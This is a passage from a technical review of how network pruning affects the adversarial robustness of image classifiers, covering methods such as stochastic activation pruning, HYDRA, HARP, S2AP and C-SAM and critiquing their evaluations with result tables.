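An earlier defence shows how badly a weak attack can mislead. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, switched off neurons at random each time a trained network classified an image. In a layer whose neurons have outputs $h_1, h_2, \ldots$, the method makes $r$ random draws, and each draw picks neuron $j$ with probability

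$$p_j=\frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}.$$

Neurons that are never drawn have their outputs set to 0. The other outputs are divided by $1-(1-p_j)^r$, the probability that the neuron is drawn at least once, so that each neuron's average output stays the same. With outputs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and four draws, the strongest neuron survives 87% of the time, with its output scaled up to 4.6, and the weakest survives 34% of the time, with its output scaled up to 2.9.

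The defence needed no extra training and seemed to work very well. Dhillon and colleagues attacked a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with gradient steps that each changed pixels by one brightness level. The number of steps equalled the maximum change allowed per pixel, measured in levels. Because the random pruning also made the gradient random, they averaged the gradient over ten random masks at each step. They also tried attack images computed on the original network, without the random pruning.

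| Limit, in brightness levels out of 255 | Original network | With random pruning | With random pruning, images made for the original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

In the last column, the direct attack did much less damage than the attack that didn't account for the random pruning. This should have been a warning, because an attacker who knows about the pruning has more information and should do more damage. Dhillon and colleagues noticed the discrepancy and attributed it to noisy gradients, which means the attack was failing for reasons unrelated to the network's robustness.

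Later that year, Athalye and his co-authors reported that they had reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% at $\varepsilon = 0.031$ by averaging the gradient over ten random masks and fixing a numerical problem. But their version of the defence mistakenly left out a step in the original, which averages the network's output over many random masks before choosing a class. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, restored this step and found that the attack no longer worked. Even with more than 10,000 steps, it made the network choose the attacker's target class less than half the time. Adversarial images computed on the original network succeeded 70% of the time.

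That suggested a better attack, in which Dhillon and Carlini ran the network forward with random pruning but computed the gradient as if no neurons had been dropped. Accuracy fell to 0.1%, so the defence had provided almost no protection. Dhillon had invented the defence and Carlini had already helped attack it, but it still took them two more years to show this properly. An attack can fail for thousands of steps even when the network has no real robustness.

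With permanent pruning, by contrast, the mask is fixed, so the gradient is exact and an attacker doesn't need to average anything. But a fixed network can still have misleading gradients, like the model with very large outputs that Croce and Hein tested, so researchers can't assume that a pruned network's gradients are reliable. Dhillon and colleagues also tried permanently removing the smallest weights, without fine-tuning, and found no gain in robustness.

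Comparing direct attacks with transferred ones is a quick check for misleading gradients. Jordao and Pedrini's pruned ResNet-56 passes it, because accuracy fell lower under the direct attack (25.28%) than under the transferred one (32.73%). Passing doesn't prove that the measured robustness is real, because the five usual warning signs don't cover every case of misleading gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022). *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, uses AutoAttack as its standard test but also invites attacks designed for a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest that the score is too high.

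### Stronger attacks at smaller limits

If ordinary networks have almost no accuracy left at 8/255, a smaller limit makes it easier to see whether pruning changes anything. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple programs can detect the altered images almost perfectly. This is another reasonable argument for a smaller limit, but it doesn't justify using a weak attack at 8/255.

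Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, used smaller limits and a stronger version of PGD, with 40 steps and a random start. They tested nine pruning methods on four networks and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table shows results for an 18-layer residual network on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, using the method that removes the smallest individual weights from anywhere in the network.

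| Weights left | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.5/255 | PGD, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.57% | 55.23% | 34.77% |
| 50% | 86.21% | 56.88% | 37.73% |
| 25% | 86.58% | 56.25% | 34.69% |
| 12.5% | 86.82% | 52.42% | 25.78% |
| 6.25% | 86.01% | 42.81% | 15.78% |

Removing half the weights seems to help robustness slightly, and removing more than three quarters clearly hurts it. The network with 12.5% of its weights has the best clean accuracy in the table, so someone choosing the amount of pruning by clean accuracy alone would pick it, but it is nine points worse than the unpruned network under attack at 1/255.

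The small gain at 50% may be chance. Merkle and colleagues attacked only 256 images per network, and at around 35% accuracy, a sample of that size has a standard error of about three points, as large as the gain. Results also vary between training runs. They trained a separate set of unpruned networks for each of the nine pruning methods, and the sets' average clean accuracy ranged from 84.43% to 86.31%, even though the networks differed only in their random seeds. Using the same images before and after pruning makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a gain of two or three points is still weak evidence. The nine-point loss is much harder to explain by chance.

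Removing many whole filters also lowered accuracy under PGD. Filter pruning did better against an attack that limits the Euclidean distance between images instead of the largest change to any pixel. Some filter-pruned networks were more accurate under this attack than the unpruned one, even after heavy pruning. Merkle and colleagues call this intriguing and don't know the cause. They also found that when they removed at least three quarters of the filters, choosing them at random preserved more clean accuracy than choosing those with the smallest weights. At a compression of 64 times, accuracy was 61.51% with random removal and 42.38% with removal of the smallest filters within each layer.

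Merkle and colleagues used only gradient attacks because they assumed, without testing it, that misleading gradients aren't a problem in pruned networks. In 2024, Piras and colleagues used a more thorough procedure that combined AutoAttack with an attack that looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the network misclassify it. The second attack let them plot robust accuracy for every limit on the size of the change, instead of just one. They applied the procedure to pruning methods designed for robustness, but it would suit ordinary pruning equally well.

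### A learned mask in 2026

The most recent results come from *Domain-Aware Pruning*, by Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026). Their method learns its mask, and it gates individual weights, not neurons. They wanted networks to work on kinds of images not seen in training. One of their datasets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They train a network on three of these styles, or domains, and test it on the fourth.

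First they train the network normally and freeze its weights. Then they train a score $\lambda$ for each weight, and keep the weight if its adjusted score is above zero:

$$\tilde\lambda=\lambda-\alpha S.$$

$S$ measures how much the domains' gradients conflict over the weight. For each pair of domains, the method counts +1 if their gradients would push the weight in the same direction and −1 if not, then averages the results and flips the sign. If all three gradients push the same way, $S=-1$ and the method is more likely to keep the weight. If one pushes the opposite way from the other two, the pairs give +1, −1 and −1, so $S=1/3$ and the method is more likely to prune the weight. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how strongly $S$ affects this choice. A separate penalty pushes the network toward the target density.

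Sazdar and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 before and after removing 80% of its weights. PGD had 5 steps at limits up to 1/255 and 10 steps above that. These are the results on PACS for the styles used in training:

| Limit | FGSM, unpruned | FGSM, pruned | PGD, unpruned | PGD, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 95.98% | 96.19% | 95.98% | 96.19% |
| 1/255 | 87.02% | 92.46% | 64.98% | 84.98% |
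| 2/255 | 80.49% | 88.37% | 35.52% | 69.32% |
| 4/255 | 72.51% | 81.62% | 15.67% | 40.67% |
| 8/255 | 65.12% | 71.45% | 5.66% | 12.41% |

At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the same unpruned network has 65.12% accuracy under FGSM and 5.66% under PGD. This 59-point difference is sixteen times the gain that Jordao and Pedrini measured with FGSM at the same limit.

The gains from pruning are also much larger here than in the earlier studies, at almost 34 points under PGD at 2/255. On OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, the gain at 2/255 was 15 points, although pruning lowered clean accuracy from 82.03% to 78.33%. Most of the advantage disappears at 8/255, where the pruned network was slightly less accurate than the unpruned network on the unseen PACS style (4.06% compared with 4.44%).

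Some of this improvement may be real. The surviving weights don't change, so pruning can only lower the norm bound on sensitivity. Sazdar and colleagues suggest that the weights on which domains disagree are also the ones that attackers exploit, but they acknowledge that these are different properties. The domain score made little difference to clean accuracy at low sparsity but improved it at high sparsity. They don't report attacks on networks pruned without the score, so any learned mask might have produced the same gains.

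Misleading gradients could also explain part of the result. The mask keeps training on the same images after the weights have stopped, which could make the network more confident about those images and so weaken the gradients that PGD depends on. Sazdar and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, which weak gradients affect less. They averaged their clean results over three seeds but give no error bars for the attacks. A simple first check would be to compute attack images on the unpruned network and test the pruned one on them. If these images lowered its accuracy more than the direct attack did, as happened with stochastic activation pruning, at least part of the measured gain would not be real robustness.

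## Learning the mask on attacked inputs

Ordinary training leaves a network with almost no robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, so there is little robustness for pruning to preserve. Adversarial training makes the network more robust, but a mask chosen on clean images may remove the neurons that this robustness depends on. Several methods therefore also attack the network during the mask search, and keep the neurons or weights that help it classify the attacked images.

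### The robust objective

The usual pruning problem asks for the mask with the lowest loss on the training images. The robust version puts an attack inside it:

$$\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^N}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta\odot m,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|m\|_0\le k$$

Learning the mask on attacked inputs is the min-max problem of adversarial training, with a mask added to the outer minimization and constrained by a budget $k$. Some methods freeze the weights $\theta$ during the search, and others train them along with the mask. Either way, each update runs PGD on the current masked network, because images that fool the network under one mask may not fool it under the next. It then adjusts the mask to lower the loss on the attacked images. Like adversarial training, this takes a lot of compute, about eleven gradient computations per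 update with ten PGD steps.

The two-neuron networks from earlier show why the attack changes the choice. Neuron A is $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2+2)$, and a positive score is correct:

| Score | At the origin | Worst case for ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A − B, with B = relu($x_2+1$) | 1 | 0.6 |
| A − B, with B = relu($1-x_2$) | 1 | −0.2 |
| A − 1, after removing B | 1 | 0.2 |

All three scores are the same at the origin, so the clean loss there is the same with or without B. The robust loss is lower with B in the first network, where B cancels part of the attack, and lower without B in the second.

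A mask that merely spoils the attack's gradients also lowers the measured loss, so the final network needs testing with a stronger attack than the one used in the search.

### Removing neurons that attacks distort

In *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2019) applied the robust objective to whole neurons and channels. Their method, ANP-VS, starts from a network trained in the ordinary way. Each neuron has a learned probability of staying on, and its gate is computed with the same noise and sigmoid as the concrete gate.

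At each step, PGD attacks the masked network, and the mask and the weights then move down separate losses. The mask's loss is the error on the attacked images plus a KL term that favours few open gates. The strength of the KL term determines how many neurons survive, so the method sets a price on neurons and has no fixed limit. The weights' loss covers clean and attacked images, and it adds a penalty on distortion, the average change that an attack causes in a neuron's output:

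$$v_k=\mathbb{E}\,|z_k-\tilde z_k|,$$

where $z_k$ is the output of neuron $k$ on the clean image and $\tilde z_k$ its output on the attacked one.

The table shows results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. The attack was PGD with 40 steps and random restarts at $\varepsilon = 0.03$, slightly below 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
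| Adversarial training, no pruning | 87.50% | 49.85% ± 0.9 | 0.050 |
| With the distortion penalty | 87.44% | 51.52% ± 0.4 | 0.024 |
| With the learned mask | 88.36% | 55.63% ± 0.9 | 0.022 |
| With both | 88.18% | 56.21% ± 0.1 | 0.016 |

The full method removed about 77% of the network and cut the arithmetic by a factor of 2.4. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD rose from 19.07% to 22.35% with about 67% of the network removed. Robustness fell above about 80% sparsity.

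Most of the gain comes from the mask, and distortion doesn't explain it well. The penalty alone and the mask alone reduced distortion by almost the same amount, but the mask raised accuracy under attack by four points more. Ordinary Bayesian pruning on clean images also halved distortion, from 0.077 to 0.037, while accuracy under PGD rose only from 13.79% to 14.30%. One reason is that a removed neuron counts as having no distortion, so any pruning lowers the average. The measure also depends on scale, so distortion falls when a neuron's output shrinks, even if its outgoing weights grow to compensate.

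A control experiment by Madaan and colleagues gives better evidence for the robust objective. They learned the mask on clean images, froze it and then trained the weights adversarially. The resulting network was only marginally more robust than the unpruned one and had lower clean accuracy. ANP-VS did significantly better, so attacking the network during the mask search seems to have helped.

The size of the gain is less certain. Adversarial training that also started from a pretrained network reached 52.25%, which makes the lead about four points instead of six. The attack may also have been too weak. A good attack at this limit should leave the ordinary VGG-16 with almost no accuracy, but the network kept 11.8% after 100 PGD steps and 13.7% after 1,000. So the accuracies of the adversarially trained networks may be too high as well.

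Madaan and colleagues say that learning the mask adds almost no computation to adversarial training, since the mask and the weights use the same attacked images. *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (2026), a method for transmitting images, penalizes attack-sensitive components in the mask's loss, but it computes a new mask for every image, so it never removes a neuron permanently.

### Learned scores for single weights

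In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) pruned individual weights in a three-stage process. They trained the network adversarially for 100 epochs, searched for a mask for 20 epochs with the weights frozen, and then fine-tuned the remaining weights adversarially for another 100. The whole process takes only 1.1 times as long with the search as it does when the smallest weights are removed instead.

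During the search, each weight has a score, and the network uses only the $k$ weights whose scores have the largest absolute values. The straight-through estimator updates every score, so removed weights can return.

The starting scores matter a lot. Sehwag and colleagues made them proportional to the weights, so the initial ranking within each layer is the same as in magnitude pruning. The table shows the accuracy of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts at 8/255. The unpruned network's accuracy was 51.9%.

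| How the mask was chosen | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights removed | 47.7% | 45.2% | 34.1% |
| Learned scores, best of four random starts | 45.2% | 42.5% | 36.8% |
| Learned scores, starting from the weights | 49.5% | 48.7% | 41.7% |
| Small network trained from scratch | 45.6% | 42.3% | 24.6% |

With random starting scores, learning the mask did worse than magnitude pruning at 90% and 95% sparsity, so the search is best seen as a way to correct a magnitude mask, at least when it lasts 20 epochs. Used this way, its advantage grows with sparsity, from 1.8 points to 7.6. Sehwag and colleagues report no spread over runs for these figures, but they did check their networks with up to 1,000 PGD steps and with AutoAttack, and found the same trend as for unpruned networks.

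They also searched for masks inside an ordinarily trained VGG-16, which had 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% under PGD. Removing half its weights, without changing the rest, raised accuracy under PGD to 43.5%. A mask over millions of weights is evidently flexible enough to work as a form of training. A mask over whole filters is far less flexible, since the 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 have only 4,224 filters.

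When Sehwag and colleagues removed half the filters instead of individual weights, accuracy under PGD fell to 38.0% with learned scores and 34.7% with magnitude pruning. Learning the mask still helped, but accuracy dropped by about 13 points, compared with 2.4 points when they removed 90% of individual weights.

### Training the weights and the channel mask together

Vemparala, Fasfous and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robust Model Compression using In-Train Pruning*, trained the weights and the mask together from the start, without a pretrained network. Their main experiments used one gate per channel. The method converts each gate's trainable number $M$ to a value between 0 and 1 with $0.5\tanh(M)+0.5$, then rounds it. The straight-through estimator lets the gradient skip the rounding.

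For each batch, a single FGSM step from a random starting point produces the attacked images, and both the weights and the gates then move to lower the loss on them. This takes two gradient computations per update, far fewer than training with ten-step PGD. Between epochs 20 and 240 of 300, the gates also get occasional updates from a loss that includes the budget term

$$L_{\text{budget}}=\max\left(\frac{\text{operations now}}{\text{operations at the start}}-\psi^*,\ 0\right),$$

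where $\psi^*$ is the target. The term vanishes once the network is small enough. Until then, it pushes hardest on layers where a channel costs many operations. Within a layer it pushes on every channel about equally, apart from the slope of the tanh function, so the loss on attacked images mostly determines which channels close.

Vemparala and colleagues compared this with a method that uses reinforcement learning to decide how much to cut from each layer, removes the channels with the smallest weights, and fine-tunes adversarially for 30 epochs. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy on clean inputs, followed by accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

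| Network | Operations left | Reinforcement learning | Mask learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 100% (unpruned) | 81.52% / 40.65% | 81.52% / 40.65% |
| ResNet-20 | 50% | 77.11% / 39.65% | 80.32% / 40.14% |
| ResNet-20 | 30% | 66.97% / 33.89% | 72.88% / 34.33% |
| ResNet-56 | 100% (unpruned) | 84.03% / 38.45% | 84.03% / 38.45% |
| ResNet-56 | 50% | 81.88% / 41.78% | 84.56% / 36.78% |
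| ResNet-56 | 30% | 74.75% / 36.95% | 83.40% / 36.89% |

Learning the mask during training gave higher clean accuracy in every case. Vemparala and colleagues describe the two methods as similarly robust, but at 50% of the operations their ResNet-56 was five points less accurate under attack than the other method's. At that size, the other method's network was even more robust than the unpruned one, perhaps because the extra fine-tuning helped. ResNet-56 lost much less accuracy than ResNet-20 when both were cut to 30% of the operations, which fits the idea that larger networks have more channels to spare. The paper again doesn't report the spread over runs.

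On VGG-16, their channel-pruned network had 82.54% clean accuracy and 38.36% under 50-step PGD. They list 52.90% and 38.00% for HYDRA with half the filters removed, even though HYDRA's network kept more weights. This comparison is weaker evidence for training weights and mask together than it looks, because the two teams also trained their networks differently and a later test of HYDRA on channels gave much better results.

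### Learning how much each layer keeps

HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer. *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (2024), or HARP, also starts from a pretrained network but learns each layer's share together with the scores. A trainable number $r_l$ determines the share $a_l$ that layer $l$ keeps:

$$a_l=(1-a_{\min})\,\sigma(r_l)+a_{\min},\qquad a_{\min}=0.1\,a_{\text{target}}.$$

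Each layer keeps a minimum share of its weights, which prevents the search from deleting a whole layer. If the target is to keep 1% of the weights, every layer keeps at least 0.1%. A coefficient that rises in steps balances the target size against the loss on attacked images.

*S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares HARP and HYDRA on ResNet-18 under AutoAttack at 8/255. With 80% of individual weights removed, HARP had 48.9% robust accuracy and HYDRA 47.6%. With 99% removed, HARP had 42.2% and HYDRA 36.1%. Pruning an equal share of every layer, as HYDRA does, seems to do little harm until some layers have almost nothing left.

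### Making the loss flat around the scores

HYDRA and HARP both rank the scores and keep the highest, so a tiny change can alter the mask. If two weights have scores of 0.501 and 0.499 with the cut-off between them, a single update can swap them. Their new method, S2AP, looks for scores at which such swaps matter little:

$$\min_s\ \max_{\|z_l\|\le\gamma\|s_l\|}\ L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta\odot M(s+z,k)\big)$$

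Here $M(s,k)$ is the mask that keeps the $k$ highest scores, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on attacked images, and $z$ is a disturbance of the scores, limited separately in each layer $l$. Each step has four parts:

1. Attack the pruned network with ten PGD steps.
2. Move $z$ one step in the direction that increases the loss, and shrink it if it exceeds the limit in any layer.
3. Compute the gradient at the disturbed scores $s+z$ and use it to update the scores.
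4. Subtract $z$ again.

The method is added to HYDRA or HARP and starts after five of their 20 search epochs. Flatness makes the result less sensitive to noise in the search. Each update uses only a small batch of images, so chance partly decides which borderline weights are in the mask when the search ends. If swapping those weights hardly changes the loss, it matters little which ones are kept. A mask that works only with one exact combination of weights is also more likely to be overfitted to the training images. The mask is binary throughout, so flatness isn't needed to protect it from a final rounding step.

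As with any binary mask, the loss jumps when a weight crosses the cut-off and is otherwise constant, so the disturbance $z$ has an effect only when it changes the mask. With $\gamma = 0.001$, the value for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the scores move by about a thousandth of their typical size, so the weights that can swap are mostly those very close to the cut-off. The true curvature of the loss is zero between jumps. Piras and colleagues report lower curvature, but they measure it with the straight-through estimator, so their result describes how the loss would respond to partly closed gates.

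These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with single weights removed, under AutoAttack at 8/255. The unpruned network had 49.36%.

| Weights removed | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.86% ± 0.16 | 50.10% ± 0.21 | 47.55% ± 0.81 | 48.30% ± 0.91 |
| 90% | 49.47% ± 0.24 | 50.34% ± 0.33 | 46.76% ± 1.34 | 47.27% ± 1.09 |
| 95% | 48.29% ± 0.44 | 49.50% ± 0.46 | 42.95% ± 1.38 | 44.21% ± 0.92 |
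| 99% | 42.24% ± 0.13 | 42.98% ± 0.39 | 36.10% ± 1.41 | 37.24% ± 1.20 |

The gains exceed the spread over runs for HARP but not for HYDRA. S2AP improved robust accuracy in 23 of 24 settings across the three CIFAR-10 networks, by 0.7 points on average and at most 1.3. Chance could explain many of the individual gains, but it is unlikely to explain a gain in almost every setting.

Part of the gain may have other causes. Piras and colleagues chose $\gamma$ from six values by robust accuracy, which favours S2AP slightly. They also fine-tuned S2AP's networks with a similar disturbance of the surviving weights, but used ordinary adversarial fine-tuning for the original methods. To separate the effect of the masks from that of fine-tuning, they tested the masks before fine-tuning, and S2AP's were better in 21 of the 24 settings. The largest difference was for VGG-16 with 99% of the weights removed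 by HARP, where S2AP raised robust accuracy from 24.2% to 36.4%. After fine-tuning, this lead fell from 12.2 points to 0.7.

The disturbance has to act on the scores to improve robustness. When Piras and colleagues disturbed the frozen weights instead of the scores during the mask search, ResNet-18 was less robust before fine-tuning than with no disturbance, for both methods and at every sparsity. At 80% sparsity with HARP, robust accuracy was 47.3% with disturbed weights, 48.9% with no disturbance and 49.6% with disturbed scores.

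The S2AP paper suggests that the method works by making the mask more stable, since the mask stays closer to the first one in the search. But the search starts from scores proportional to the weights, so the first mask is close to what magnitude pruning would choose. Staying near it may only mean that the mask changes more slowly, and that alone doesn't make the mask robust.

The results on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, are much more erratic. S2AP helped in 20 of 24 settings, but its effect ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 11.2. With HYDRA alone, the robust accuracy of a wide residual network was 36.3% with 90% of its weights removed, 44.0% with 95% and 31.2% with 99%. These jumps are much larger than the reported spreads, which are about one point or less. On ImageNet, S2AP gained 1 to 4 points with a ResNet-50.

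All these results are for single weights. Piras and colleagues also pruned whole channels on CIFAR-10, and report robust accuracy without any spread:

| Network and reduction in operations | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 4 times fewer | 49.60% | 50.36% | 49.32% | 50.85% |
| ResNet-18, 15 times fewer | 48.28% | 48.63% | 38.69% | 39.79% |
| VGG-16, 4 times fewer | 47.37% | 48.18% | 47.02% | 47.33% |
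| VGG-16, 15 times fewer | 37.38% | 37.17% | 33.15% | 34.53% |

S2AP's average gain is again about 0.7 points, but the spread for single-weight pruning reached 1.4 points with HYDRA, so these eight numbers are weak evidence that it helps channel pruning. HARP's learned layer shares make a much bigger difference. With 15 times fewer operations, HARP leads HYDRA by almost ten points on ResNet-18 and by four on VGG-16.

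Sehwag and colleagues removed half the filters from every layer of VGG-16, which leaves roughly a quarter of the operations, and HYDRA's accuracy under PGD was 38.0%. In the table, HYDRA has 47.0% after a similar cut, under a stronger attack. Differences in training are a likely reason, so the original result probably overstated the damage from removing whole filters.

Each search step already takes about eleven gradients, and S2AP adds one more, which should make the search take about 9% longer. Going by the hours that Piras and colleagues list, it actually took between 6% and 23% longer.

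### Making the loss flat around a soft mask

C-SAM, the method from *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (January 2026), uses gates between 0 and 1, so it has to round them after the search. It sets the highest gates in each layer to 1 and the rest to 0. This rounding disturbs the mask, for example by moving a gate from 0.3 to 0 or from 0.8 to 1. If the network's predictions barely change when the gates move that far, rounding should do little harm.

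To achieve this, C-SAM adds random noise of up to 0.5 in either direction to every gate, clips the result to between 0 and 1, and penalizes the difference between the predictions under two such noisy masks:

$$L_{\text{stab}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|p_{C_1}(x)-p_{C_2}(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $p_C(x)$ is the list of class probabilities with mask $C$.

Random noise imitates rounding poorly, though. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 equally strong channels whose gates are all at 0.5, so the sum is 50. The noise is independent for each gate and mostly cancels, so the sum typically moves by about 3. If rounding keeps 70 of the channels at full strength, the sum becomes 70. A network can therefore be stable under the noise and still change a lot when the gates are rounded. The method's consistency term covers this case better because it compares the soft mask directly with its rounded version.

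C-SAM also replaces the attack with a fixed change to each image. A generative model makes faces smile or puts a sunrise behind flowers, and a standard filter adds fog to CIFAR-10 images. Let $Z$ be the largest change in any class probability, and let $d$ be half the lead of the top class over the second. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, $d$ is 0.25. If $Z<d$, the predicted class can't change. The loss penalizes the ratio $Z/d$, mainly when it is above 1. The search doesn't look for the worst change to each image, so this isn't a min-max problem, and the reported results don't show whether the networks resist PGD or AutoAttack.

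The mask search doesn't use the labels either. The weights are frozen, and the loss rewards stable, confident predictions whether or not they are correct. A mask that made the network confidently predict one class for every image would do well on most of the loss terms. In practice, the starting gates, which are proportional to the size of the weights, and the later fine-tuning seem to prevent this.

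The paper measures robustness with a probabilistic certificate. An image passes if the prediction stays correct for at least 99.9% of random strengths of the change. The table shows the share of 100 test images that passed, for ResNet-18 with half of its parameters removed as whole channels. DepGraph is the structured pruning method of Fang's team. Each cell gives two results, the first with fewer altered images added to the training set and the second with more.

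| Network | Smiling faces | Flowers at sunrise | Fog on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 66% / 71% | 84% / 81% | 80% / 86% |
| DepGraph | 50% / 60% | 67% / 77% | 73% / 70% |
| C-SAM | 64% / 66% | 80% / 83% | 76% / 73% |

C-SAM does better than DepGraph in all six comparisons, by 3 to 14 points, but worse than the unpruned network in five of them. With 100 images, each figure has a standard error of about four or five points, and the paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs. The advantage over DepGraph is probably real for faces and flowers, but the results for fog are too close to show which method is better.

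The paper's largest gain, 42 points, is for pruning single weights. A GoogLeNet (a convolutional network from 2014) passed on 49% of the face images with C-SAM and on 7% with magnitude pruning. But the magnitude-pruned network was also less accurate on unchanged images, at 44% compared with 71% for C-SAM.

There is little evidence that flatness itself helps. In a test with single weights on the face images, removing the noise penalty lowered the share of images that passed from 74% to 68%, a difference of six images. Reducing the noise from 0.5 to 0.1 lowered the number that passed by four, and raising it to 0.8 lowered it by eight.

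C-SAM's search is also longer than S2AP's. It takes 100 epochs, as many as the initial training and the fine-tuning together, and each step runs the network four times, once with each of two noisy masks, once with the rounded mask, and once with a third noisy mask on the altered image.

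## Whether the mask, the remaining capacity or the retraining decides robustness

A pruned network differs from the network it came from in three ways: it has lost particular neurons, it has fewer neurons in total, and it has usually trained for longer. Any of these could change its robust accuracy, so comparing the network before and after pruning doesn't reveal the cause. To separate them, researchers have to vary one and hold the others fixed:

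| Possible cause | What to vary | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Which neurons remain, including a random choice | Neurons per layer, retraining |
| Capacity | How many neurons remain | Rule for choosing them, retraining |
| Retraining | Its length and type, with the unpruned network retrained too | Mask |

Liu, Sun and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, a network with the pruned layer sizes that started from fresh random weights usually did about as well as the pruned network. With adversarial training, starting from a large network seems to help more.

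### Pruning a large robust network or training a small one

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, compared the two routes to a small robust network. Their pruning method, RAP-ADMM, keeps the weights $\theta$ that the network uses, a copy $z$ that always meets the budget, and a running total $u$ of the differences between them. Each round has three steps:

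1. Attack the training images with PGD and train $\theta$ on them, with an extra penalty $\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-z+u\|^2$ that pulls $\theta$ towards the copy.
2. Set the copy to $\theta+u$, but keep only the filters with the largest norms in each layer and set the others to zero.
3. Add $\theta-z$ to $u$.

Suppose a layer may keep two of its four filters, which have norms of 2.0, 1.5, 0.6 and 0.3. The copy keeps the first two, so the penalty pulls the other two towards zero. If the loss on attacked images holds the third filter at 0.6, its running total grows by 0.6 per round. By the third round, $\theta+u$ has a norm of 1.8 for this filter, so it replaces the second one. The loss on attacked images therefore influences which filters are kept, even though the method ranks them by norm.

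Ye and colleagues varied the width of their networks from 1 to 16. A ResNet of width 16 is an ordinary ResNet-18, and halving the width leaves about a quarter of the weights. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD (40 steps at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on MNIST, 10 steps at 8/255 on CIFAR-10).

| Network | Final width | Adversarially trained from scratch | Pruned from width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
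| LeNet, MNIST | 1 | 11.35% / 11.35% | 96.19% / 87.79% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 2 | 11.35% / 11.35% | 98.07% / 89.95% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 4 | 98.15% / 91.38% | 98.87% / 94.77% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 8 | 98.85% / 93.51% | 99.01% / 95.44% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 57.16% / 34.40% | 64.17% / 37.99% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 71.16% / 42.45% | 71.80% / 42.86% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 77.35% / 44.99% | 78.85% / 47.19% |
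| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 77.26% / 47.28% | 81.83% / 48.00% |

The huge gains are all over small networks that failed to learn at all when trained from scratch. Where training from scratch worked, pruning raised accuracy under PGD by between 0.4 and 3.6 points, including on a third network, a LeNet for CIFAR-10. Part of that gain may come from extra training, since the pruned networks inherited weights that had already been trained for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10. Ye and colleagues made the comparison fairer by doubling a small network's training time if its loss was still falling, but they don't report repeated runs, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

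The same experiments also vary capacity while holding the method fixed. The unpruned ResNet of width 16 had 49.31% accuracy under PGD. Cutting its width to a half lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, to a quarter by 2.1, to an eighth by 6.5, and to a sixteenth by 11.3. The size of the starting network made almost no difference. ResNets pruned to width 1 had between 37.78% and 38.01% accuracy, whether they started at width 2, 4, 8 or 16.

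On MNIST, Ye and colleagues also tested the pruned networks on attack images made for unpruned ones. For eight of nine pruned networks, these images did less damage than a direct attack, and for the ninth the two attacks were within 0.1 points of each other. So the PGD results show no sign of misleading gradients, at least on this dataset.

### Why small networks fail to train

The figure of 11.35% is the share of ones among MNIST's test digits, so the smallest networks had learned to predict "1" for every image. Mądry and colleagues had seen small networks collapse like this, and *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) reports the same collapse in small LeNets that learn normally on clean images.

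A network of width 1 has enough capacity to be robust, although Ye and colleagues conclude otherwise. In their table, the pruned network has the same layer sizes and reaches 87.79%, so good weights exist at that size, but training from scratch didn't find them.

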